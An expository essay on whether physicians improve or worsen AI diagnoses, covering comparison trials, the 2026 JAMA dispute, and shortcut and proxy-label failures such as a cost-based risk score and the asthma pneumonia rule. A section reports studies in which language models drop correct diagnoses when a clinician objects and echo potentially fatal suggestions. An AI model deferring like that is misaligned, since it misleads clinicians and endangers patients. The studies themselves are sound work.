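But a physician's first answer may become less independent over time. The students who worked with a biased AI tended to repeat its errors after they stopped using it, and something similar may have happened to clinicians in a case study by Kwong and colleagues, which Vicente and Matute cite. After repeatedly seeing a model's predictions, the clinicians began to make different decisions without intending to, possibly because they had worked out which criteria the model used. If the model is biased, a physician may come to share its bias before she records her first answer.

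## Studies comparing AI alone with a physician who uses it

If physicians could pick out a model's errors, they would correct them and follow the rest of its advice, which would make them more accurate than the model alone. Researchers can test this by giving the same cases to a model and to physicians who use it. If the physicians score lower, the model was right and they were wrong in more cases than the reverse.

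In an experiment with CORA, which answers dermatology questions and cites passages, the system was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%), and physicians who saw its answers were right in 608 (82.6%). The physicians ended up right in 31 decisions where CORA was wrong, and wrong in 67 where it was right. They did worse than CORA mainly because, in 61 of those 67 decisions, they started with a wrong answer and never adopted CORA's correct one.

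When physicians using a model score the same as the model alone, the result is hard to interpret. Physicians who copy every answer will get the model's score, but so will physicians who correct ten of its errors and reject ten of its correct answers. Researchers need the answers for each case to distinguish the two.

### Which partner was stronger at the start

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. At least 20 were in medicine, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). People with an AI generally did better than people without one, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI improved people's results when they were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person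 made its results worse.

In one of the experiments, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell real reviews from fake ones has little basis for correcting it.

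If that is right, physicians are best at detecting the model's errors on tasks where they least need its help. But the experiments did not randomly assign people to be better or worse than the AI, and their tasks differed in many other ways. Most also predate the use of large language models in medicine. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which similarly found that physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone.

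### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested whether professional radiologists do better when they have information that an AI model lacks. The radiologists estimated the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays, sometimes with the model's predictions and sometimes without. The researchers also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history. The model used only the X-rays, so the history gave the radiologists an advantage over it.

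The history made the radiologists' assessments more accurate. The model's predictions did not improve accuracy on average, although the model was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions improved assessments in some cases and worsened them in others.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with those of an ideal reader who weighs each piece of evidence correctly. They found that the radiologists gave the model's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, which tends to preserve their errors. The radiologists also treated the prediction and their own reading as independent, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose a shadow on the lung makes a radiologist 70% sure of pneumonia, and the model also gives 70% because of that shadow. If she treats the model's estimate as separate confirmation, she may become 84% sure without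 having learned anything new.

The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the model, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the model. A history the model lacks therefore helps the combination only if the radiologist knows how far it should move her from the model's estimate. The history in this experiment was written down, so a later model could read it too. The experiment doesn't show what a physician gains from seeing the patient.

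### Two trials with GPT-4

Goh and colleagues ran two randomised trials in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. In the first, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only their usual resources, an adjusted difference of two percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

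The researchers wrote a careful prompt for GPT-4 when they tested it alone, while the physicians asked it whatever they liked. Some physicians may have asked narrow questions and never seen the answer behind GPT-4's score, so this shortfall doesn't show that they rejected good advice. It is weaker evidence about detection than the shortfall in CORA, where every physician saw the answer.

The second trial, *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), tested how well physicians decide what to do next for a patient. Ninety-two physicians worked through five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it. GPT-4 alone scored about one point higher than the physicians who used it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

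The trials had different results on whether GPT-4 helps physicians, but physicians with GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone in either. Physicians may have benefited more in the second trial because it tested treatment plans rather than diagnoses. A diagnosis is often either right or wrong, so a physician has to give up her own to benefit from the model's. A treatment plan is scored on many separate points, so she can add a blood test that GPT-4 suggests and keep the rest of her plan. The physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra thought.

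### Emergency patients on paper

In a study published in Science in April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, on real emergency cases. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports that they gave it the triage notes of 76 patients at a Boston hospital, which included vital signs, a short history and first impressions. The model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors).

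This comparison is better evidence than one based on invented cases, because the notes were as untidy as real ones. But the model was right about only about nine more patients than the better physician. No group of physicians used o1-preview, so the study can't directly show whether physicians would have improved or worsened its answers. The model was wrong about roughly 25 of the 76 patients. The overall percentages don't show how many of those 25 the attending physicians got right, which we would need to know to judge how much a physician could have added.

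Brodeur and colleagues also gave o1-preview five written cases about treatment. According to TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work*, o1-preview scored 41.9 points higher than physicians who had used GPT-4 and 41 points higher than GPT-4 alone. Almost all of its lead over the physicians therefore reflects the difference between the two models, so the result does not prove that physicians hold AI back.

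The models have improved since these studies, so the results may not hold for the latest ones. A better model makes fewer errors for physicians to catch, but it may also persuade them more easily. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) compares recent studies of physicians and language models. It notes that most rely on simulated cases and do not establish that the models are safe or effective in real care.

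### The dispute of August 2026

In August 2026, JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI alone will probably provide better care than physicians do, whether or not the physicians use AI, in five tasks: gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They expect physicians who check the AI's work to make it worse. They think AI working alone could be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

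Some of the cited evidence is about physicians who use AI, including the reviews of 106 and 52 studies. Most of the rest compares AI with physicians who don't use it. Medical Economics lists several examples. OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of 302 of those cases. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was correct about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a 2023 trial, patients with diabetes reached the right insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI and more than 56 days with standard care.

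These results show that AI can do well on its own, but not that it would do worse if a physician checked its output. The insulin trial, for instance, had no group in which a physician checked each of the AI's doses. To argue that such checks do harm, Emanuel and colleagues rely mainly on the two reviews and on research into algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when told that it is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject found this tendency, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

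Two of the four people who wrote the JAMA article have a financial stake in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary-care company that uses AI, and his father Vinod has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. In Khosla Ventures' *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla describes Curai as a company where doctors supervise AI assistants. Curai therefore currently sells the kind of care that the JAMA article predicts AI alone will surpass. Because the article depends on judgments about which studies matter and what they show, readers have reason to check those judgments, though the Khoslas' interests don't make the studies themselves wrong.

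In an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Emanuel argues that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to add an error than to remove one. This is plausible, since most overrides are mistaken when wrong advice is that rare. However, o3 was right in 60% of its cases and o1-preview in 67%. With that many errors, whether physicians do more good than harm depends on how well they catch them.

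The American Medical Association had long held that AI should assist physicians, and its chief executive, John Whyte, said that medicine is more than a set of tasks. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that he doubts people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Patients may well prefer a physician, but this doesn't show that the physician would notice if the model was wrong. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes a related argument by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that a human clinician must remain accountable for treatment however accurate AI becomes, though a clinician can accept that responsibility and still be unable to recognise bad advice.

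TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports Whyte's more relevant objections, which are that many of the studies were simulations, some were not blinded, and not all of them support the conclusion. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulations and that physicians matched or beat AI in a few recent studies. They blame the shortage of real-world tests partly on rules about liability, regulation and payment.

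In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji says that many studies score AI on processes, such as taking a history or following a guideline. Hospitals have spent decades trying to improve care by measuring processes, such as whether a physician ordered the recommended test, but better processes have not always made patients healthier. Ranji thinks studies of AI may repeat this mistake. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary-care clinics, in which a language model that supported clinicians' decisions improved their written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed.

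A higher score for AI alone doesn't prove that patients benefit. The same limitation applies to the studies in which physicians did well, including the one in which physicians who used GPT-4 gained 6.5 points. The Kenyan trial also had no group treated by AI alone, so it can't show whether the clinicians' judgment protected patients from the model's errors or kept them from benefiting from its good advice.

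### What a written case leaves out

Most of these studies give the physician and the model the same written facts, which affects both sides of the dispute. In the earlier example, the patients had identical records, but some looked grey and were sweating. If a written case based on one of those patients mentions the sweating, the model has that information too. If the case omits it, the physician never learns of it. Either way, the physician loses the private information that might have shown her the model's estimate was too low.

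These studies use written cases, so they test whether physicians can improve on a model when both have the same evidence. Meehl's findings suggest that they usually can't, and the results mostly agree. Emanuel and colleagues go beyond those results when they conclude that review will worsen actual care, where physicians and models have different evidence. But the AMA can't assume that physicians' extra information makes up for the good advice they reject, since the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had useful extra information and still combined it poorly with the model's predictions.

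Whoever writes up a case has also done some of the diagnostic work by choosing which facts to include. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees that AI will often beat physicians when given "a curated set of facts", but he doubts that patients know which facts matter. He cites an Oxford study in which language models were much worse at diagnosing cases from ordinary people's descriptions than from written clinical summaries.

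In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the people in the Oxford study were passing on somebody else's symptoms, and that one described "the worst headache" of the patient's life as a bad one. They also cite AMIE, a Google system that interviewed actors playing patients. Physicians who judged the interviews rated AMIE well at drawing out the patient's complaints in 97% of cases, against 50% for the physicians it was compared with. This answers the claim that AI needs somebody else to collect the facts. But the interviews took place by text chat, so the interviewing physicians could not see a grey face or hear a patient struggling for breath.

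Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best example uses real patients. Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) studied 461 online urgent-care visits in which an AI questioned the patient by chat and made recommendations, and a physician then saw the patient by video. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77% of visits and the physicians' final ones in 67%. Emanuel and Baker-Butler take this as a case where physicians had the AI's advice and still did worse than the AI.

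The physicians in this study did have private information, but the study has other weaknesses. The AI's recommendations were available to the physicians, but Zeltzer and colleagues did not know whether they had looked at them, so a physician who decided differently may not have been rejecting the advice. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. They also worked from the records, so if a physician withheld an antibiotic because the patient looked well on the screen, and didn't write that down, her decision could look like a mistake. The study covered only common complaints, such as respiratory and urinary symptoms, and only visits where the AI was confident enough to make a recommendation. It is a reason to take the JAMA argument seriously for simple online visits, but it is much weaker evidence about an emergency department.

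### Models that change their answer when a physician objects

The model in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment used only the X-ray, so the radiologist's opinion could not change its prediction. A physician can tell a chatbot what she thinks, which may change its answer. If she is wrong and the answer changes to match hers, she no longer sees a disagreement that could have alerted her to the mistake.

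In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) simulated such conversations with 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models. They asked each model for a list of possible diagnoses, then asked again after adding a clinician's list and telling the model to make its own analysis. When the clinician's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average than they had alone, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, included it 29.8 points less often. When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often, though some of this increase was probably due to copying.

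The models also repeated bad suggestions about what to do next. GPT-4o repeated about 78% of the clinician's suggestions that expert raters had judged potentially fatal. A physician who reads her own idea in the model's answer may think the model reached it independently and become more confident in her mistake.

In a further test, Lopez and colleagues had a simulated physician argue with the model after it chose a diagnosis. Sometimes she argued for the right diagnosis when the model was wrong, and sometimes for a plausible wrong one when the model was right. The models switched to her diagnosis at very different rates:

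| | Model wrong, physician right | Model right, physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | almost 100% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3-80B with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

A physician would learn almost nothing from GPT-4o's reaction about whether she was right to object, because it switched to her diagnosis nearly every time. In the earlier worked example, a cue justified overriding the model only if it was at least 2.43 times as common when the model was wrong as when it was right. GPT-5 without reasoning switched only about 1.9 times as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With reasoning, the ratio was roughly four, which would be enough. But GPT-5 with reasoning still failed to adopt the physician's diagnosis in about 73% of the cases where she was right, so its failure to switch would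 be a poor reason for her to back down.

The researchers supplied the physician's arguments in this test. Most models were less likely to change a correct diagnosis when the argument against it was weak than when it was strong, so a real physician with a weak argument might do less harm. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed a correct diagnosis more often when the physician asserted a different one without giving reasons (74% of cases) than when she explained why (43%).

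Lopez and colleagues found that telling the models that the clinician was unsure of her reasoning removed most of the harm it did to their lists of diagnoses when she was wrong, and kept the benefit when she was right. They also recommend that clinicians get the model's answer before giving it their own, at least with models that change their answers easily. This is compatible with asking physicians to record their answer first, as long as the software doesn't pass that answer to the model.

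A model's answer can also depend on how the physician is described to it. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, gave three models 308 examination-style questions along with a physician's answer. When that answer differed from its own, Claude Sonnet 5 switched to it in 3.5% of cases if it was attributed to a medical student and 14.4% if it was attributed to a specialist. All three models were also somewhat more likely to follow a physician described as American than one described as Cameroonian.

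Some deference to specialists is reasonable because they are more often right, but an unsupported claim about a physician's record can also make a model defer. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 that the physician had been right and the model wrong in all nine previous cases, although no such cases existed. The model then corrected 69.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 32.2% when it was given no record, but it also gave up 11.1% of its right answers, compared with 1.6%.

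Arguments had a much larger effect than titles. GPT-4o changed 1.2% of its right answers when a physician only named a wrong one, and 31.2% when the physician added a plausible but invented argument. It corrected 93.5% of its mistakes when given a valid argument for the right answer. It therefore distinguished good arguments from bad ones to some extent, and did so better than in Lopez and colleagues' test, perhaps because many of the wrong answers here were less plausible. GPT-4o also wrote the invented arguments, which may have made them unusually persuasive to it.

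In one set of high-risk questions, GPT-4o was told that the physician had a perfect record and that the evidence was 95% certain. Its stated confidence averaged 91.5 out of 100 when its final answer was wrong and 92.0 when it was right, so a physician would have trouble using it to notice a wrong answer.

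## Studies of stored records: when the model's extra knowledge was real and when it was false

A physician can't tell from a model's stated confidence, or from how readily it changes its answer, whether it has detected something real about the patient. Researchers with stored records can judge this better because they can compare the model's output with data it wasn't given, such as later illnesses or X-rays from another hospital. They have done this for several models that predicted well for reasons nobody could see. Some had found signs of disease that physicians missed, while others had learned how a hospital marks its X-rays or treats its sickest patients, and a physician who saw only the output would have had trouble telling the two kinds apart.

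### One model trained on pain, another on cost

Osteoarthritis wears away the knee joint, and radiologists grade the damage on an X-ray from 0 to 4. In the US, Black patients report much more knee pain than others, even when their X-rays have the same grade. The extra pain may have causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the grading scale may miss some damage, since doctors developed it decades ago among white British patients. The cause affects treatment, because knee surgery makes sense only if the pain comes from the knee.

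In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues looked for knee damage that radiologists' grades missed. They trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays, mainly to predict how much pain the patient reported in that knee rather than the radiologist's grade, and tested it on 1,295 other patients. Black patients' pain scores were worse than other patients' by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of it. Among patients with the same network score, the gap was 6.1 points, 43% smaller than the original gap.

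Pierson and colleagues tested whether the network was detecting damage or just recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. Within racial groups, where recognising race is no help, it still predicted pain better than the grade did. Among patients who started with the same amount of pain, those with a worse score from the network were more likely to be in severe pain at later visits, and their X-ray grades tended to worsen slightly more. This is good evidence of real damage, because radiologists could eventually see some of it themselves.

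Part of the network's advantage came from the patients in its training set. When the researchers removed all Black patients from that set, the network's score accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. With equally large training sets that included Black patients, the average was 4.9 times as much.

The score is still a weak guide to any one patient's pain, however. It explained 16% of the variation, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not say which features of the knee it used. The 2024 paper *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* says that the model eliminated racial disparities in how X-rays are assessed. This overstates the result, because more than half of the gap in pain remained. The remaining gap could come from stress or from damage that the network also missed.

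Patients can tell a physician that they are in pain, but the physician can't see whether the knee is the cause, and a low grade is a reason to look for another one. In Pierson and colleagues' data, Black patients had lower odds of knee surgery than other patients and about twice the odds of treatment with opioids. If surgeons had chosen patients by severe pain and the network's score, 22% of Black patients' knees would have qualified, compared with 11% under a similar rule based on the grade. It is unknown whether surgery would have helped these extra patients, because the researchers had only records.

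In the other case, the choice of label did harm. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined the commercial program, mentioned earlier, that used spending as its measure of illness. Hospitals used its risk score to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The researchers obtained the scores of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital and linked them to their medical records. The yearly averages show how badly spending tracked illness:

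| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |

Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses but cost only 12% more. They went to the emergency department more often and to ordinary appointments less often. A program that predicts cost will therefore give a Black patient the same score as a healthier white one. At the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

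The program predicted costs accurately, according to the slides in SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, so testing it against cost, its own label, would not have revealed this. The researchers found the bias only when they compared the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. They also trained a new version on patients' health data, which reduced the bias by 84%, according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased*. The original program did not account for nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with fewer than 8,000 for the new one.

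Physicians had a chance to correct the original program. The hospital automatically enrolled patients above the 97th percentile. For other patients above the 55th, it sent the primary care physician information about the patient and asked whether the extra help would be useful. The physicians' review seems to have made little difference. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that removing the bias would have raised the Black share of patients receiving help from 17.7% to 46.5%, but the Black share of patients actually in the program was 18.2%. The comparison is rough because some patients may have declined a place.

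A physician who saw patients one at a time could notice when one was sicker than his score suggested and recommend him, but she could not see that this happened more often to Black patients. The hospital also never asked her about patients whom the program had wrongly placed below the 55th percentile.

### Why one label helped and the other harmed

Pain and cost are both proxy labels, recorded quantities that stand in for something harder to measure. Neither is a very good proxy. Cost depends on access to care as well as illness, and pain depends on stress as well as damage to the knee. To see why only one of them misled, let N be what the hospital wants to know, L the label on the same scale, and X the data the model receives. A well-trained model learns

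E[L | X] = E[N | X] + E[L − N | X]

The first term on the right is the average true need of patients with the same data, and the second is the average error in their labels. If that error is the same for every value of X, it raises or lowers every score equally and the ranking remains correct. If the error varies with something in X, it can put patients in the wrong order.

The knee network received only an X-ray. Stress at work may add to a patient's pain, but it doesn't show in the bones, so the network couldn't learn to predict that part of the label directly. It might have done so indirectly, mainly through race, which is why the tests within racial groups were so important. The cost program learned from insurance claims. Claims show which patients have used little care in the past, and these patients tend to cost less than their illness would suggest, so the program could predict this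 error along with the illness. If Pierson and colleagues had also given their network each patient's income and address, it might have learned to predict stress and counted it as knee damage.

Training on physicians' judgments has a different drawback. A network trained on radiologists' knee grades would have learned to overlook whatever the radiologists overlooked, and would have scored well for doing so. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* therefore recommends labels such as death or patient-reported pain. This advice is sensible, but death can also be a misleading label, as the asthma case below shows.

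A physician can use some of this reasoning without any data if she knows the label. If the maker says that a score predicts cost, she can work out that it will probably be too low for people who have trouble getting to appointments. She won't know by how much, but she'll know which patients to worry about. If the maker says only that the score measures "risk", she can't work this out.

*Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) uses clustering, which groups similar patients without needing a label. The method still depends on what the records contain, and people who receive less care have less recorded about them.

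### The sex of a retina and the source of an X-ray

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye, including the retina and its blood vessels. Ophthalmologists could not tell a patient's sex from these photographs and had no reason to try. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported a neural network that predicted sex from them with an AUC of 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in a 2020 letter that nobody had yet replicated the result.

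Two replications followed in 2021. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes one of them, *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, by Korot, Pontikos and colleagues. They used 175,825 photographs from UK Biobank, a large collection of health data from volunteers, and their model reached an AUC of 0.93. It identified sex correctly in 86.5% of the UK Biobank photographs and 78.6% of those from elsewhere. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, by Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, used 135,667 images from a mixed population of patients and reported an AUC of only 0.80. With three-dimensional scans of the retina, the AUC rose to 0.90.

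The first result was therefore probably too optimistic for ordinary patients, but the model's ability to predict sex from the photographs is real. It persisted across different collections of images and improved when the images showed more of the eye's anatomy. The label is also hard to dispute, because a patient's sex is in the record and doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the photograph. This is unusually clear evidence that an image can contain information its expert readers don't see, although a physician who can look at the patient has no use for this particular information.

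People have since found part of the pattern. Korot and colleagues' model relied heavily on the fovea, the spot responsible for sharp central vision, and Munk and colleagues' on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters in elementary school students* lists some measurable differences, including that women's photographs have more green and blue than men's, a more oval disc, and an upper artery that runs closer to the fovea. A simple formula using such measurements reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. As with the slurred downstroke in the ECGs, a physician who has read about these differences can look for them, but people searched for them only after a model had succeeded.

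Pneumonia models that seemed to show the same sort of ability depended partly on shortcuts. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems to test how well neural networks trained in one place would work in another (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*). The networks learned to recognise where an X-ray came from and often did worse on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data.

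A model can score well just by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 of 1,000 X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, but only 10 of 1,000 from another do. A model that ignores the lungs and rates everyone at the first hospital as high risk and everyone at the second as low risk would have an AUC of 0.78 on the combined X-rays, counting ties as half. It would look useful, but within either hospital its AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

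When COVID-19 arrived, many researchers built X-ray models using images of infected patients from one collection and other images from a different one, so any difference between the collections could serve as a sign of the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that these models appeared accurate but failed at new hospitals. The models had relied on features such as the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray, other annotations and the borders of the image, according to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches in Classification of Chest Radiographs*.

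*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19 in Chest X-ray Images* explains that DeGrave and colleagues discovered this partly with networks that generate images. Such a network can redraw an X-ray to look more like those of infected patients, so researchers can see what changed. For the COVID-19 models, the redrawn X-rays showed changes that had nothing to do with the lungs. The developers of the Swedish ECG model used much the same technique and found a change in the heartbeat. In both cases, a person who knew the anatomy had to judge whether the change made medical sense.

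External validation, which means testing a model on patients from places or periods it was not trained on, exposes many shortcuts. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers and multiple models of X-ray devices* (2024) notes that developers commonly test a model on a sample from the same population as the training data instead, which leaves any shortcut undetected. DeGrave and colleagues warn that even external data are not enough, because a new hospital may share the old one's practices. If staff at both places use a portable machine for patients too ill to stand, a model that recognises portable X-rays will do well at both without using any information about the lungs.

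A sensible-looking explanation does not rule out the problem either. To address it, Bassi and Attux removed everything except the lungs from X-rays before giving them to the model, as described in *Impact of Lung Segmentation*. The resulting heatmaps agreed with the areas radiologists thought important, but the study still found signs that the model's results depended on the database.

Whether a physician could notice a shortcut depends on how it affects results at her hospital. If the model relies on the style of the side markers, and her hospital uses the same markers on every X-ray, the shortcut will push every patient's result in the same direction. She may well notice if the model flags nearly everyone for COVID-19. A model that responds to the portable machine is much harder to catch. Patients X-rayed in bed really are sicker, so its warnings will often be correct, but they will add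 nothing to what her colleagues knew when they ordered the portable X-ray. She would need to see how the model ranks patients who were all X-rayed on the same machine, which a hospital can test on old images in an afternoon.

### Untested heart attacks and the asthma rule

The remaining two models used medical records, and their predictions conflicted with physicians' decisions. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's 2022 study of emergency visits, the model predicted a high risk of heart attack for many patients whom physicians had not tested, and it was largely right about the care physicians should have given. A pneumonia model from the 1990s was dangerously wrong when it predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma, whom physicians treated as urgent.

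Mullainathan and Obermeyer had to rule out the possibility that physicians knew better. A physician who leaves a high-risk patient untested may have seen that he looks well, which isn't in the record. In the earlier example, 100 patients have identical records and an average risk of 10%, but 20 look grey and 80 look well. If physicians test the 20 and send the 80 home, only about four of the 80 will have a heart attack, half as many as the model predicts. This gap would show that physicians were using real private information, but not that they were right to skip the test. If guidelines recommend testing above a risk of 2%, the 80 patients should have been tested too, because their risk is 5%.

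The untested patients later had cardiac events at rates above the guidelines' thresholds. This matters because the model's predictions alone would not have settled the question, especially as the missing ECGs had inflated some of them.

The opposite mistake, testing patients whose predicted risk was low, is easier to establish. If a physician tests such patients because they look grey, and that is a useful sign, their results should be positive more often than the model predicts. If the results are nearly always negative, the sign was not useful. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that physicians did test many predictably low-risk patients who gained nothing from it.

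A doubt remained about the untested patients, because a heart attack after an emergency visit does not prove that a test would have prevented it. To address this, the researchers compared emergency department shifts that tested more patients with shifts that tested fewer. High-risk patients did better if they arrived during a shift that tested more. The physicians' private information, such as whether a patient looked grey, can't easily explain that. Patients don't choose when to have chest pain according to who is on duty, so both groups should have included similar patients. The comparison could still mislead if the staff who tested more were also better at treating heart disease.

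The physician in the emergency department had none of this information. She didn't know which of the patients she sent home went on to have a heart attack, and she couldn't compare them with a group from another shift.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for a standard statistical formula. But another program in the project, which produced written rules, learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

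The rule that asthma patients were less likely to die of pneumonia described the records correctly. Doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. Suppose that 5 in 100 die with intensive care and 20 in 100 would die at home. A model trained on the records predicts a 5% risk of death. If the hospital sends asthma patients home because of that low figure, 15 more in every 100 will die.

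The model's extra knowledge is false for a physician deciding whom to admit, because the model predicts deaths under the usual care and the physician is using it to decide whether to withdraw that care. The label was accurate, since the deaths were real and the hospitals had recorded them. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says the same model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die given the treatment they normally receive. Asthma patients do die less often with that treatment, so the model's extra knowledge is real for the insurer.

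The researchers concluded that the neural networks had almost certainly also learned the rule about asthma. They could have repaired that one error, but they could not see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive especially careful treatment and so appear safe to send home. The researchers chose the less accurate formula because they could read and change the weight it gave each fact.

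Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues tried to get the accuracy without losing the readability. Their model has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is whether the patient dies, and g converts the average risk to a scale on which separate contributions can be added. β₀ is the starting value. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one fact, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. A physician can inspect and redraw each curve. On data from 14,199 patients with pneumonia, the model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than that of any other method compared on those data. The asthma rule was plainly visible in the curve for asthma.

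The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. It rated patients as safer when nobody had measured their blood urea, which builds up when the kidneys fail. Physicians tend not to order that test for people who look healthy, so the missing result gave the model some of the physicians' private information indirectly, much as the predictions of sepsis models can reflect the suspicions of the staff. If physicians began to order the test for everyone, or to skip it because the model rated a patient as safe, whether a patient had been tested would no longer indicate how healthy the patient looked to the physician.

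A physician at the bedside would almost certainly have caught the asthma error if she saw the rule, since any physician knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If she saw only a low risk estimate for a particular patient with asthma, she might have attributed it to his age or his good blood pressure. An explanation would have helped a great deal here, because the rule was a plain statement that she could compare with what she already knew, whereas a heatmap's bright patch over a bone had to be interpreted first.

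But physicians who can read a model's rules still may not be able to tell whether a surprising rule is an error or a discovery. A cardiologist in 2015 who had read the rule "a slurred downstroke in aVL raises the risk of sudden death" might have deleted it, because nothing she had learned would have supported it. An emergency physician who saw how little weight Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model gave to chest pain might have increased that weight and restored the mistake that the model avoided. Caruana and colleagues recognised the asthma rule as wrong because they knew how hospitals treated patients with asthma. They were less sure about chest pain and lung disease, and said that they would investigate before editing the curves.

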